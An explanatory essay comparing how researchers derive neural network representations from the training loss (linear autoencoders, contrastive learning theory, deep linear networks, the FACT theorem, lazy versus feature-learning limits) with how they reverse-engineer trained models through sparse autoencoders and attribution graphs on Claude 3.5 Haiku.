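# Deriving a neural network's representations from its training loss, compared with reverse-engineering the trained network

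## What is the difference between deriving a representation and finding one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Training leaves the network with an internal encoding of its inputs that no programmer wrote. Researchers can calculate this encoding in advance from a description of the training, or they can train the network and then examine the encoding it learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the second approach, explains why researchers need either approach: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

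### The basic terms

A network receives its input as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and a layer's activations together form the network's representation of that input. Language models also have a representation of each word before any layer acts on it. This is the word's embedding, a vector looked up in a table of weights. Since 500 activations specify a point in a 500-dimensional space, researchers tend to describe representations geometrically, in terms of which inputs lie close together and along which directions the inputs spread out.

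The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. It works on the training loss, which is the average over the training examples. The population loss is the average over the whole distribution those examples came from. Nobody can compute the population loss for English text, but for a distribution with a known formula it is often simpler than the training loss, because it doesn't depend on which examples happened to be sampled.

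A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as being written in French. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space, with the property more strongly present the further the activation vector extends along that direction. Barez and colleagues define a feature more cautiously, as a geometric structure, perhaps a direction or a curved surface, whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how the model behaves with respect to that concept.

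Eigenvectors and eigenvalues, two terms from linear algebra, recur throughout the subject. A matrix turns one vector into another, usually with a different direction. An eigenvector of the matrix is a vector that keeps its direction or exactly reverses it, changing only in length, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. The covariance matrix of a set of data points holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Its eigenvectors are the principal components of the data, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that component. If the data are people's heights and arm spans, the first principal component is roughly overall size, because the two measurements rise and fall together. The second, which has much less variance, is arm span relative to height.

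### The two approaches

The analytical approach derives a representation from how the network is trained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the components of training: the architecture, the data, the task (the objective that the loss measures) and the learning rule, including the starting weights. All of these can be inspected, and Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to theory, because the components interact nonlinearly across a huge number of weights. The theorist writes the loss as a formula, simplifies the problem until it is mathematically tractable, works out which weights training must produce, and reads the representation off them. The result is always conditional on the simplifications, and the theorist can explain it by tracing which term in the formula was responsible. Simon and colleagues propose the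 name "learning mechanics" for a mature theory of this sort.

In the empirical approach, researchers start with a trained network and study what training produced. They record activations on chosen inputs, inspect the weights, and change parts of the network to see how the output responds. One such change is ablation, which removes or replaces part of the activations. Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The main branch of this work is mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the name in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), and its practitioners soon began comparing their work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of the label. The strictest technical meaning requires a causal account of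 how intermediate representations turn input into output, while the loosest covers all research on interpreting AI models. Barez and colleagues use a fairly strict definition, which requires both studying the network's internals and intervening on them.

Deriving a representation means describing it before anyone has looked inside the trained network, while finding one means describing it afterward. Both approaches use mathematics and experiment. Theorists train networks to check their predictions, and people who reverse-engineer networks use plenty of linear algebra.

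### One small network, studied both ways

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. In a linear autoencoder the units apply no nonlinear function. Take the smallest interesting case, with two inputs x₁ and x₂ and one hidden unit. Both inputs average zero, x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Let the hidden unit's weights be (cos θ, sin θ), a vector of length one at angle θ to the x₁ axis. The hidden activation is then

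h = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ,

and this one number is the network's entire representation of the input. To reconstruct, the network uses the same weights again and outputs (h cos θ, h sin θ). In the plane, this amounts to dropping each data point perpendicularly onto a line at angle θ. The loss is the average squared distance from the points to the line.

The derivation needs only Pythagoras. A point's squared distance from the origin equals h² plus its squared distance from the line. Averaged over the whole distribution, the squared distance from the origin is 4 + 1 = 5. The average of h² is 4 cos²θ + sin²θ, with no cross term because the inputs are uncorrelated. Subtracting gives the population loss:

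L(θ) = 5 − 4 cos²θ − sin²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ.

The loss is 4 at θ = 90°, where the hidden unit copies x₂, and 2.5 at 45°. It reaches its minimum at θ = 0, where the unit copies only x₁ and the remaining loss is 1, the variance of x₂. The covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1, so its eigenvectors lie along the two axes and the x₁ axis is the first principal component. More generally, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) note in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that, by a 1936 theorem of Eckart and Young, the best linear autoencoder with k hidden units projects the data onto the space spanned by the top k principal components.

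An experimenter would skip the algebra, draw some data, start from a random angle, run gradient descent and print the weights. With 100 samples from a Gaussian distribution with uncorrelated inputs, the sample covariance typically differs from zero by about 0.2. If it is 0.2 and the sample variances equal the true ones, training settles at about 3.8° and the printed weights are (0.998, 0.066), or the same pair with both signs reversed. The training loss is 0.987, slightly better than the theoretical optimum of 1, because the line is fitted to the sample. The population loss at that angle is 1.013, slightly worse than the optimum.

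Both methods show that the network keeps the first input. The experiment also shows that gradient descent actually reached this solution on real data with the code as written, which the formula for L(θ) cannot show. But the printed weights don't explain why. From one trained network, nobody can tell whether the network kept x₁ because x₁ varied more, because of where the weights started, or because of a quirk in the program. It is also unclear whether the 0.066 is a small but real use of x₂ or an accident of sampling. Retraining on fresh data and with different variances would settle these questions one at a time, while the formula settles them together. Its coefficient 3 is the difference between the two variances, so we can predict without training more networks that every angle would do equally well if the variances were equal, and that the network would keep x₂ if x₂ had variance 9.

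This gap is much larger for large models, and position papers from the theory side often criticize it. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that researchers who identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically do not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a copy of GPT-2 Small trained from another random seed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) similarly argues that mechanistic interpretability has no theoretical framework for defining features or predicting when they will emerge. These criticisms are fair to make of an experimenter who has only one set of trained weights, but they do not support the theoretical approach in cases where theorists cannot write down a tractable loss.

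The derivation has a gap too, because finding the lowest point of a loss does not show that training reaches it. The slope of L(θ) is 3 sin 2θ, which is zero at 90° as well as at 0°, so a network that started at exactly 90° would stay there with a loss of 4. From any other start, sufficiently small steps carry the angle to 0° or to 180°, which is the same line with the signs reversed. A random start almost never lands on exactly 90°, so training with such steps almost always reaches the lowest point here, but showing this took a second calculation, about the path of training. *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) lists among common misconceptions the belief that the linear autoencoder is a convex problem (one with a single bowl-shaped valley) and therefore trivial. It argues that anyone who trains by small blind steps has to study the whole landscape. Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in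 *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders*, analyse cases in bigger networks where training stays trapped away from the principal-component solution, depending on the starting weights. The trap requires directions along which the training data do not vary at all, and the two-input example has none.

The loss can also leave part of the representation undetermined. The example assumed that the network encodes and decodes with the same weights. If the two sets of weights are separate, doubling the encoding weights and halving the decoding weights gives identical outputs, so the loss no longer fixes the size of h. With several hidden units, any invertible mixing of the units leaves the loss unchanged as long as the decoder undoes it. The loss then determines which subspace the network keeps, but not what any single unit encodes.

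Kunin and colleagues took up this problem because of a surprising result. In 2018 Plaut had reported, both as an observation and as a theorem, that the individual principal components can be recovered from the weights of a trained linear autoencoder. The symmetry just described should have made this impossible. Kunin and colleagues found that the training code included L₂ regularisation, a common extra term in the loss that penalises large weights. They proved that this term makes the encoder and decoder mirror each other and allows the principal components to be recovered from the decoder by a standard matrix factorisation. Plaut's observation was correct, but the theorem was retracted. A derivation may not describe a trained network if the loss in the code differs from the loss it assumes. Here the difference was discovered only because Plaut's measurement contradicted the symmetry argument.

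### Why "bottom-up" is a confusing name for either

The meaning of "bottom-up" and "top-down" depends on the writer. A theory can be called bottom-up if it starts from the loss and the learning rule and works towards large models. Simon and colleagues use that picture when they speak of a theory that "builds all the way up". In interpretability research, however, "bottom-up" normally refers to reverse-engineering a trained network. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up because it assembles explanations from neurons and circuits. Their own method, which they call top-down, looks for the overall pattern of activity that goes with a concept such as honesty and then reads or manipulates it. Both methods are empirical because they take measurements from an existing network.

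In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) also call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up, but they define the term differently. For them, top-down researchers start with a human concept and search the network for it, whereas bottom-up researchers claim to start without a theory. Vilas and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this, because researchers still have to choose which components to examine, at what level of detail, and which behaviours to count as responses.

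In neuroscience, "top-down" describes the approach of starting from an objective and working out what an optimal system would look like, as in *The Computational Lens* (2023) and *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020). By that convention, deriving a representation from the training loss is a top-down method, although neuroscientists have to guess the brain's objective, whereas the training loss is known. The terms "analytical" and "empirical" avoid the clash because they describe what the researcher does, without implying which end of the system is the bottom.

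## How does one get from a loss to a representation?

Deriving the representation for the autoencoder with one hidden unit required only the Pythagorean theorem. Larger networks require more mathematics, but theorists follow much the same sequence of steps.

Theorists first write the population loss as a function of the weights and work out which properties of the data appear in it. For the linear autoencoder, only the covariance matrix appears, so two datasets with the same covariances lead to the same optimum, even if they differ in other ways. Most derivations need a reduction like this, because theorists can measure the covariance matrix of natural images but can't write down their full distribution. If the loss is still too hard to analyze, they replace it with a similar one or take a limit, such as infinitely many neurons per layer.

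Next, the theorist solves the problem and lists the solution's symmetries, which are the changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. These symmetries, such as the free mixing of hidden units in the autoencoder, show which parts of the representation the loss does not determine. Finally, the theorist trains networks, ideally including some that violate the assumptions, and compares them with the prediction.

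Theorists commonly carry out the solving step in one of three ways. They look for the minimum of the loss, track how the weights change during training, or use only the fact that the gradient is zero where training stops.

### Finding the lowest point: contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an image network without labels. The training program makes an altered copy of each image, known as an augmentation, by cropping it, blurring it or changing its colours. The loss is low when the network assigns similar representations to an image and its copy, and dissimilar ones to different images. This works surprisingly well, given that blurring and cropping have little to do with recognising objects. Baradad and colleagues found in 2021 that even contrastive training on images of noise produces features that help to recognise real photographs. To investigate why the method works, Torralba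 and Weiss (2026) calculated the optimal representation in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*.

The usual contrastive loss, InfoNCE, has two parts when the batches of images are large. The alignment part is the average squared distance between the representations of an image and its copy. The uniformity part measures how evenly the representations spread out, and it is hard to analyse because it compares every image with every other through exponentials. If the representations follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is infinite, the uniformity part depends only on their covariance matrix. Torralba and Weiss used this simpler expression throughout and called the resulting loss GUPA. With the total variance held fixed, the uniformity part is lowest when the representation is "white", meaning it has the same variance in every direction.

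To reduce the data, Torralba and Weiss used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. Each wave has a frequency, a power (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where the stripes lie). They assumed that the image statistics are stationary, meaning they are the same everywhere in the frame. The wave coefficients of stationary images become Gaussian and pairwise independent as the image size grows. The only statistic left is the power spectrum g(k), the average power at each frequency k.

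With simple augmentations, the optimum then follows with almost no calculation. Suppose a crop only shifts the image, with whatever leaves one edge returning at the opposite edge. This moves the stripes but doesn't change their power. A change of brightness affects only the zero frequency, a change of contrast multiplies every power by the same factor, and an ideal blur removes everything above a cutoff. A network can output the power at several nonzero frequencies below the cutoff, divide each by g(k), and rescale the result to a fixed length. It then represents an image and its augmented copy identically, so the alignment part is zero. Its outputs are also uncorrelated with equal variance, so the uniformity part is at its minimum. Both parts are as low as they can be, so this representation is a global optimum.

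A small convolutional network can compute it by sliding small patterns of weights, called filters, across the image. The filters are sinusoids (plain striped patterns), and the network squares their responses, averages them over the image and rescales them.

Added noise makes the problem harder, because no simple network can ignore noise completely. Each frequency now has a cost c, which is how much its measured power varies between two copies of an image, relative to how much it varies between images. In matrix form, the costs are the solutions of

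Bv = cΣv,

where B describes the differences between copies and Σ is the covariance across images. In general this equation mixes frequencies together. For stationary images both matrices are diagonal, so each solution v is a single frequency and its cost is a ratio of two numbers. With noise of variance σ², the cost is (16σ²g + 8σ⁴)/g², which is large where images have little power.

The fixed total variance must still be divided among the frequencies. Torralba and Weiss used waterfilling, an algorithm from communications engineering that adds variance in small steps, each time to the frequency where it lowers the loss most. The benefit shrinks as a frequency receives more variance. Suppose three frequencies have costs 0.1, 0.3 and 1.9, and the loss's temperature is 1. The algorithm gives them about 60, 40 and 0 percent of the variance, so the optimal network ignores the third. For natural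 images, the result is partial whitening, in which the network is most sensitive to a middle band of frequencies. It weakens the low frequencies because they are so strong, and drops the highest ones because noise swamps them.

To test the theory, Torralba and Weiss trained one-layer convolutional networks with 256 filters on six synthetic datasets and three real ones, including ImageNet. With simple crops, the filters converged to sinusoids on all nine datasets. Sinusoids also appeared on photographs of centred faces, which are far from stationary, perhaps because the network averages over the whole image. But with state-of-the-art augmentations, which used crops of random size and shape and stronger colour changes, the network learned small localised patterns instead. Those filters also improved recognition more than partial whitening did. The derivation explains a good deal about simple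 contrastive learning, but not the filters learned under the augmentations practitioners prefer.

The symmetries do not fully determine the representation in this case. Rotating an optimal representation gives another optimal one, and with the easy augmentations, all sets of permitted frequencies are equally good. Even sinusoidal filters are not necessary, since different combinations of filters and final-layer weights can compute the same output. Torralba and Weiss could prove that the filters must be sinusoids only for a network whose final layer they froze at a random orthogonal matrix. In practice, the frequencies the network learned depended partly on the length of training, with higher ones appearing later. Recognition accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, peaked at around 100 passes through the data and then fell, although the loss kept improving. The location of the minimum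 cannot explain this, so predicting which frequencies a network will use requires studying the training itself.

### Following the training: deep linear networks

The classic model for studying training is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions. With two layers, its output is W₂W₁x, so it can only compute what a single matrix could. Training is still nonlinear because the two weight matrices multiply each other. Saxe and colleagues solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), and much of the later theory builds on their solution.

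If the inputs are white and the loss is half the squared error, the population loss is a constant plus ½‖C − W₂W₁‖², where C is the matrix of correlations between target outputs and inputs, so training depends on the data only through C. The singular value decomposition splits C into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength λ. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each mode trains independently of the others.

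For a single mode, let a be its weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second. The loss is ½(λ − ab)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights obey

da/dt = b(λ − ab) and db/dt = a(λ − ab).

If both weights start at a small value s, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(λ − u).

This is the logistic equation. The product starts at s², grows exponentially at first at a rate of 2λ, and levels off at λ. It takes a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) to grow from s² to within s² of λ, and it reaches λ/2 halfway through that time.

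If two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and s² = 0.001, the strong mode is complete at about ln(4000)/4 ≈ 2.1 and the weak one at about ln(1000) ≈ 6.9. At time 2.1 the weak mode has reached only about 6 percent of its final strength, so the hidden layer then encodes essentially one direction of the input. In a single-layer network, by contrast, the equation is du/dt = λ − u, and both modes, starting from zero, would reach half strength at the same time, about 0.7. The staggered learning comes from the multiplication of the layers, which makes a mode's growth rate depend on its current size.

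As in the autoencoder with separate encoding and decoding weights, the minimum of the loss does not fix the size of the hidden activations. The equations do, given the starting weights, because a² and b² change at exactly the same rate and their difference stays constant throughout training. Weights that start equal and small both end at √λ. For whole matrices, the conserved quantity is W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. Simon and colleagues describe how later work traced such conserved quantities to symmetries of the network, as Noether's theorem does in physics, and found similar ones in nonlinear networks. Ordinary training, with its finite steps and random batches, conserves them only approximately. Even with exact conservation, a rotation of the hidden layer remains undetermined and depends on the random starting weights.

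White inputs and aligned starting weights are strong assumptions, but the solution matches simulations that start from small random weights. Simon and colleagues report that, across many analyses, deep linear networks tend to learn a few strong components first. Small starting weights and greater depth both strengthen this tendency. Nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones.

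*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to networks with ReLU units, the common kind that replace negative values with zero. On any given input, a ReLU unit is either on or off, and the units that are on form a linear network. Jarvis and colleagues therefore modelled the ReLU network as a set of linear pathways that gates switch on for particular inputs. They tested the idea on four data points that a network could separate either with a flat boundary, using a margin of 2Δ, or with a nonlinear rule that ignores the margin. They solved the training equations for a gated network implementing each solution and found that the flat one is faster to learn when Δ exceeds √(2/3), about 0.82, and the nonlinear one is faster below that. Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever gated network was faster, so at small margins they learned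 the nonlinear rule even though a flat boundary could still separate the data.

The weak point of the derivation is the choice of gates. Jarvis and colleagues guessed them from the structure of the problem and confirmed the guess by comparing it with trained ReLU networks. They also describe a way to extract gates from a ReLU network by clustering. So for a harder task, the derivation may need measurements from a trained network before it can start.

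### Using only the end of training: FACT

For a realistic network, nobody can find the global minimum or solve the equations of training. But once training has finished, the gradient is zero, and this constrains the weights. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar et al., 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this condition to derive a formula, called FACT, for what a layer represents.

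Take any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let hᵢ be the layer's input on training example i, and ℓᵢ the loss on that example. Suppose that training includes weight decay, the L₂ penalty that played a part in the autoencoder dispute, with strength γ. With n examples, the training loss is the average of the ℓᵢ plus (γ/2)‖W‖². Setting its gradient with respect to W to zero gives

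γW + (1/n) Σ pᵢhᵢᵀ = 0,

where pᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. Now multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀpᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's input, which we can call qᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/nγ) Σ qᵢhᵢᵀ.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the input directions the layer amplifies, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the amplification factors. According to the theorem, the layer's features are a sum over the training examples, with each input weighted by how sensitive the loss still is to it.

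A layer can satisfy FACT without being at the end of training, as a model with one weight shows. Let the output be wx, the target 2x, the average of x² equal to 1, and the loss half the squared error. FACT becomes w² = w(2 − w)/γ. With γ = 0.1, one solution is w = 2/1.1 ≈ 1.82, which is where training ends. The other solution is w = 0, where the gradient is not zero. This false solution comes from the multiplication by Wᵀ.

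A more serious limitation is that the right-hand side of FACT contains the trained network's own gradients. FACT therefore relates two properties of a trained network and, unlike the optimal filters of Torralba and Weiss, can't be computed from the dataset alone. But it applies to real data and to every layer that multiplies by a matrix, with no assumption about the input distribution.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed FACT as a replacement for the Neural Feature Ansatz, an empirical rule that Radhakrishnan and colleagues published in 2024. According to the ansatz, WᵀW is proportional to some power of the average gradient outer product, a matrix that measures how sensitive the network's output is, on average over the data, to each direction of the layer's input. The rule fits many trained networks well, but it started as an educated guess, and nobody knew when it should fail.

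To compare the two, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, FACT generally correlated more strongly with WᵀW than the ansatz did. They also designed a task to make the ansatz fail. The target was 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input was the point (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so the ansatz predicts that the first layer will amplify those two. But the network must also fit the few other inputs, and the coefficient of x₃x₄ is fifty times larger, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. The cosine similarity with the true WᵀW was 0.994 for FACT and below 0.068 for the ansatz, where 1 is a perfect match. Another drawback of the ansatz is that its power has to be adjusted, while FACT has no such setting. In deep linear networks, the correct power depends on the depth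 and is 1/L for L layers.

FACT's advantage is much smaller in practical use. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had built a learning algorithm that repeatedly updates the features of a simple similarity-based predictor to satisfy the ansatz. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the ansatz with FACT, average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.22 percent, against 85.10 for the original and 83.71 for the same predictor without feature learning. They also showed that the two rules often agree because, for a broad class of these predictors, both produce sums of the same form that differ only in how they weight pairs of examples. On a modular arithmetic task, the two weightings were nearly proportional.

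FACT does not describe how features develop during training, since its correlation with WᵀW is low for most of training and rises sharply only near the end. It also requires weight decay, because the formula divides by the weight decay coefficient γ.

### What identifiability theorems add

All of these derivations describe a representation in terms of the data the network receives. Many researchers also want to know whether the representation captures the factors that produced the data, such as an object's position or colour. Identifiability theorems address this question. They assume that each observation x = g(z) is generated from randomly drawn hidden variables z, and they prove that the best possible network recovers z up to some simple transformation.

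Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved such a theorem for ordinary classifiers in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. In their data-generating process, each class c has a centre v_c on a sphere, and the hidden variables z of its members cluster around that centre with a probability proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the cluster is. The function g can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it never maps two different z to the same observation. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

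The core of the argument is short if all classes are equally common. The network computes a representation f(x) and scores each class by w_c·f(x), where w_c is a vector of weights. The difference between two classes' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities. At the optimum this ratio must be the true one, so for every class c, compared with class 1,

(w_c − w₁)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v₁)·z.

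Both sides are linear, one in f(x) and the other in z. With enough classes pointing in different directions, these equations determine f(x), and the solution is a matrix times z that no longer involves the complicated function g. Recovering ten hidden variables requires at least eleven classes, and a classifier with only two would determine just a single direction.

Unlike the other derivations, this one covers a whole family of datasets and doesn't require knowing g. It would also explain why researchers can often read a property of the input off a network's activations with a simple linear formula. Reizinger and colleagues recovered the hidden variables in simulated data that matched their assumptions. They could also linearly decode stand-ins for such variables from networks trained on ImageNet.

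However, the theorem describes the global optimum and does not show that training reaches it. The unknown matrix can also mix the variables, so individual neurons may not correspond to single variables. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out that the theorem requires as many representation dimensions as hidden variables, whereas large networks probably encode many more variables than they have dimensions. They also acknowledge that the assumption of a true generating process is controversial. For photographs or text, nobody can check whether the data arose from clusters on a sphere.

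### Exact solutions of different problems

Theorists call many of these results exact, but "exact" can mean that they solved the true loss, solved an approximation to it, or found an answer that holds only in a limit.

The deep linear solution is exact for the true loss, but it simplifies the network and the data. It is therefore unclear whether its network, which has no nonlinear functions, resembles the ones people use. FACT is exact for the true loss of a practical network, but it relates quantities that one has to measure.

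Torralba and Weiss exactly solved the GUPA loss, which approximates InfoNCE. They give no mathematical bound on how far its optimum might lie from that of InfoNCE, but their experiments are good evidence for the approximation in the cases they tried. A standard 18-layer network reached nearly identical recognition accuracy when trained with each loss, and their one-layer network learned sinusoids under InfoNCE as well.

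Their reduction of the data to a power spectrum is exact only in the limit of infinitely large images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, but Torralba and Weiss checked the wave coefficients of all 50,000 training images and found most of them close to Gaussian, so the limit was harmless here. Taking a limit can also change the behaviour the theorist set out to explain. The best-known example is the limit of infinitely wide networks.

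### When a limit removes the features

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and the output

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢφ(uᵢx),

where φ is the nonlinear function and all the weights start as random numbers of ordinary size. The factor 1/√n keeps the output from growing with the width. One step of gradient descent moves each uᵢ by an amount proportional to vᵢ/√n, so each hidden activation changes by roughly 1/√n. With 10,000 units that is about 1 percent, and with a million units about 0.1 percent. The output behaves differently, because it adds up n small changes, each multiplied by another vᵢ/√n. Their sum is proportional to the average of vᵢ², which does not shrink as n grows. An infinitely wide network of this kind can therefore fit its training data while its hidden representation stays exactly where it started.

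Theorists call such training "lazy". It is mathematically convenient because the network behaves like a linear model with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. The theory accurately predicts how well this model performs on new data, but it doesn't explain what the network learned to represent. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with the word-embedding model word2vec. In the lazy limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random, even after training. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) notes that the embeddings' accuracy on word analogies was close to zero.

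Infinite width alone does not prevent a network from learning features. Yang and Hu showed that another scaling, which for this small network amounts to dividing the output by n instead of √n and raising the learning rate to match, makes the activations move by an amount that does not vanish. They also proved that, for a broad family of scalings, every infinitely wide network whose training is stable and changes its output either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but never both. Networks of ordinary width learn features under the standard scaling in common software, but taking the width to infinity under that scaling gives a fixed kernel, so the most obvious limit of an ordinary network loses its features.

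Finite networks can be lazy too. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions of the smaller network. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved.

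*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* argues against dismissing the lazy limit, because tiny changes in individual neurons add up to a large effect on the output. It also proposes a way to recover features from those changes. For the hidden activations themselves, however, the evidence favours the feature-learning limit. In Yang and Hu's word2vec experiments, finite feature-learning networks came closer to their infinite-width limit as they grew wider, and the limit performed best.

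Such work assumes that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis, and describe it as a widely shared belief that nobody has yet proved or even stated precisely. It would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit that they could not get any other way.

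## What does reverse engineering establish about large models?

The theories described so far simplify the network, the data or the loss. Researchers who reverse-engineer a network don't need these simplifications because they study the trained network itself, but the network's size makes this difficult.

Two papers that the AI company Anthropic published together in March 2025 show how researchers reverse-engineer a language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

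### One prompt, step by step

The first step is to choose a behaviour. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The output would be the same whether Haiku first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or had memorised a similar sentence from its training data.

Haiku is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to these vectors. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

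The next step is to find features. Single units are a poor starting point because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can instead train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a given property from the activations. But they have to choose the property first, so they would find a representation of Texas this way only if they thought to look for it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

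A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It takes an activation vector h, computes a much longer vector z of feature activations, and rebuilds h from them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function that keeps the activations from going negative. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the simplest version, the loss is

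L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most features to zero. The columns of W_dec must have length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, just as the earlier linear autoencoder could halve one set of weights and double the other. A newer version, TopK, keeps only the k largest activations and needs no penalty.

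The penalty also makes the loss depend on the directions of the features, whereas rotating the hidden units of a linear autoencoder leaves its loss unchanged. In the sparse autoencoder, an activation vector of length one adds α to the loss if a single feature pointing in the same direction represents it, but 1.41α if two perpendicular features represent it equally. This is why researchers hope that training will find the network's own features. But if "red" and "square" often occur together, a separate feature for "red square" also lowers the penalty, whether or not the network treats the combination as a unit.

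Ameisen and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding its own input, it predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The loss is

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖wᵢ‖aᵢ),

where y is an MLP's true output, ŷ is the prediction, aᵢ is a feature's activation and wᵢ its output weights. The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. The researchers labelled the relevant ones by reading the texts that activated them, and grouped features with similar roles under names such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

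To trace the connections between features on the chosen prompt, they swapped the MLPs for the transcoder's features, added an error term wherever the two differed, and froze the attention patterns at the values from the real run. The result reproduces the model's output on this prompt exactly. It also makes the direct interactions between features linear, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. Drawing these contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm removes about nine in ten nodes, which loses about 20 percent of the explained behaviour.

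In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so both original guesses were partly right.

To test whether these results for the replacement model also hold in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their original values. This is a stronger change than the usual ablation, which only removes the features. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku output other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it output something other than a capital. The most informative test used a matching prompt about Oakland. The researchers identified the features that stood for California and put them in place of the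 Texas features in the Dallas prompt, which made Haiku output "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groups before they measured these effects, but some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Their technique holds the early layers at the altered values, so the features there must change as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also say that they typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

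### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

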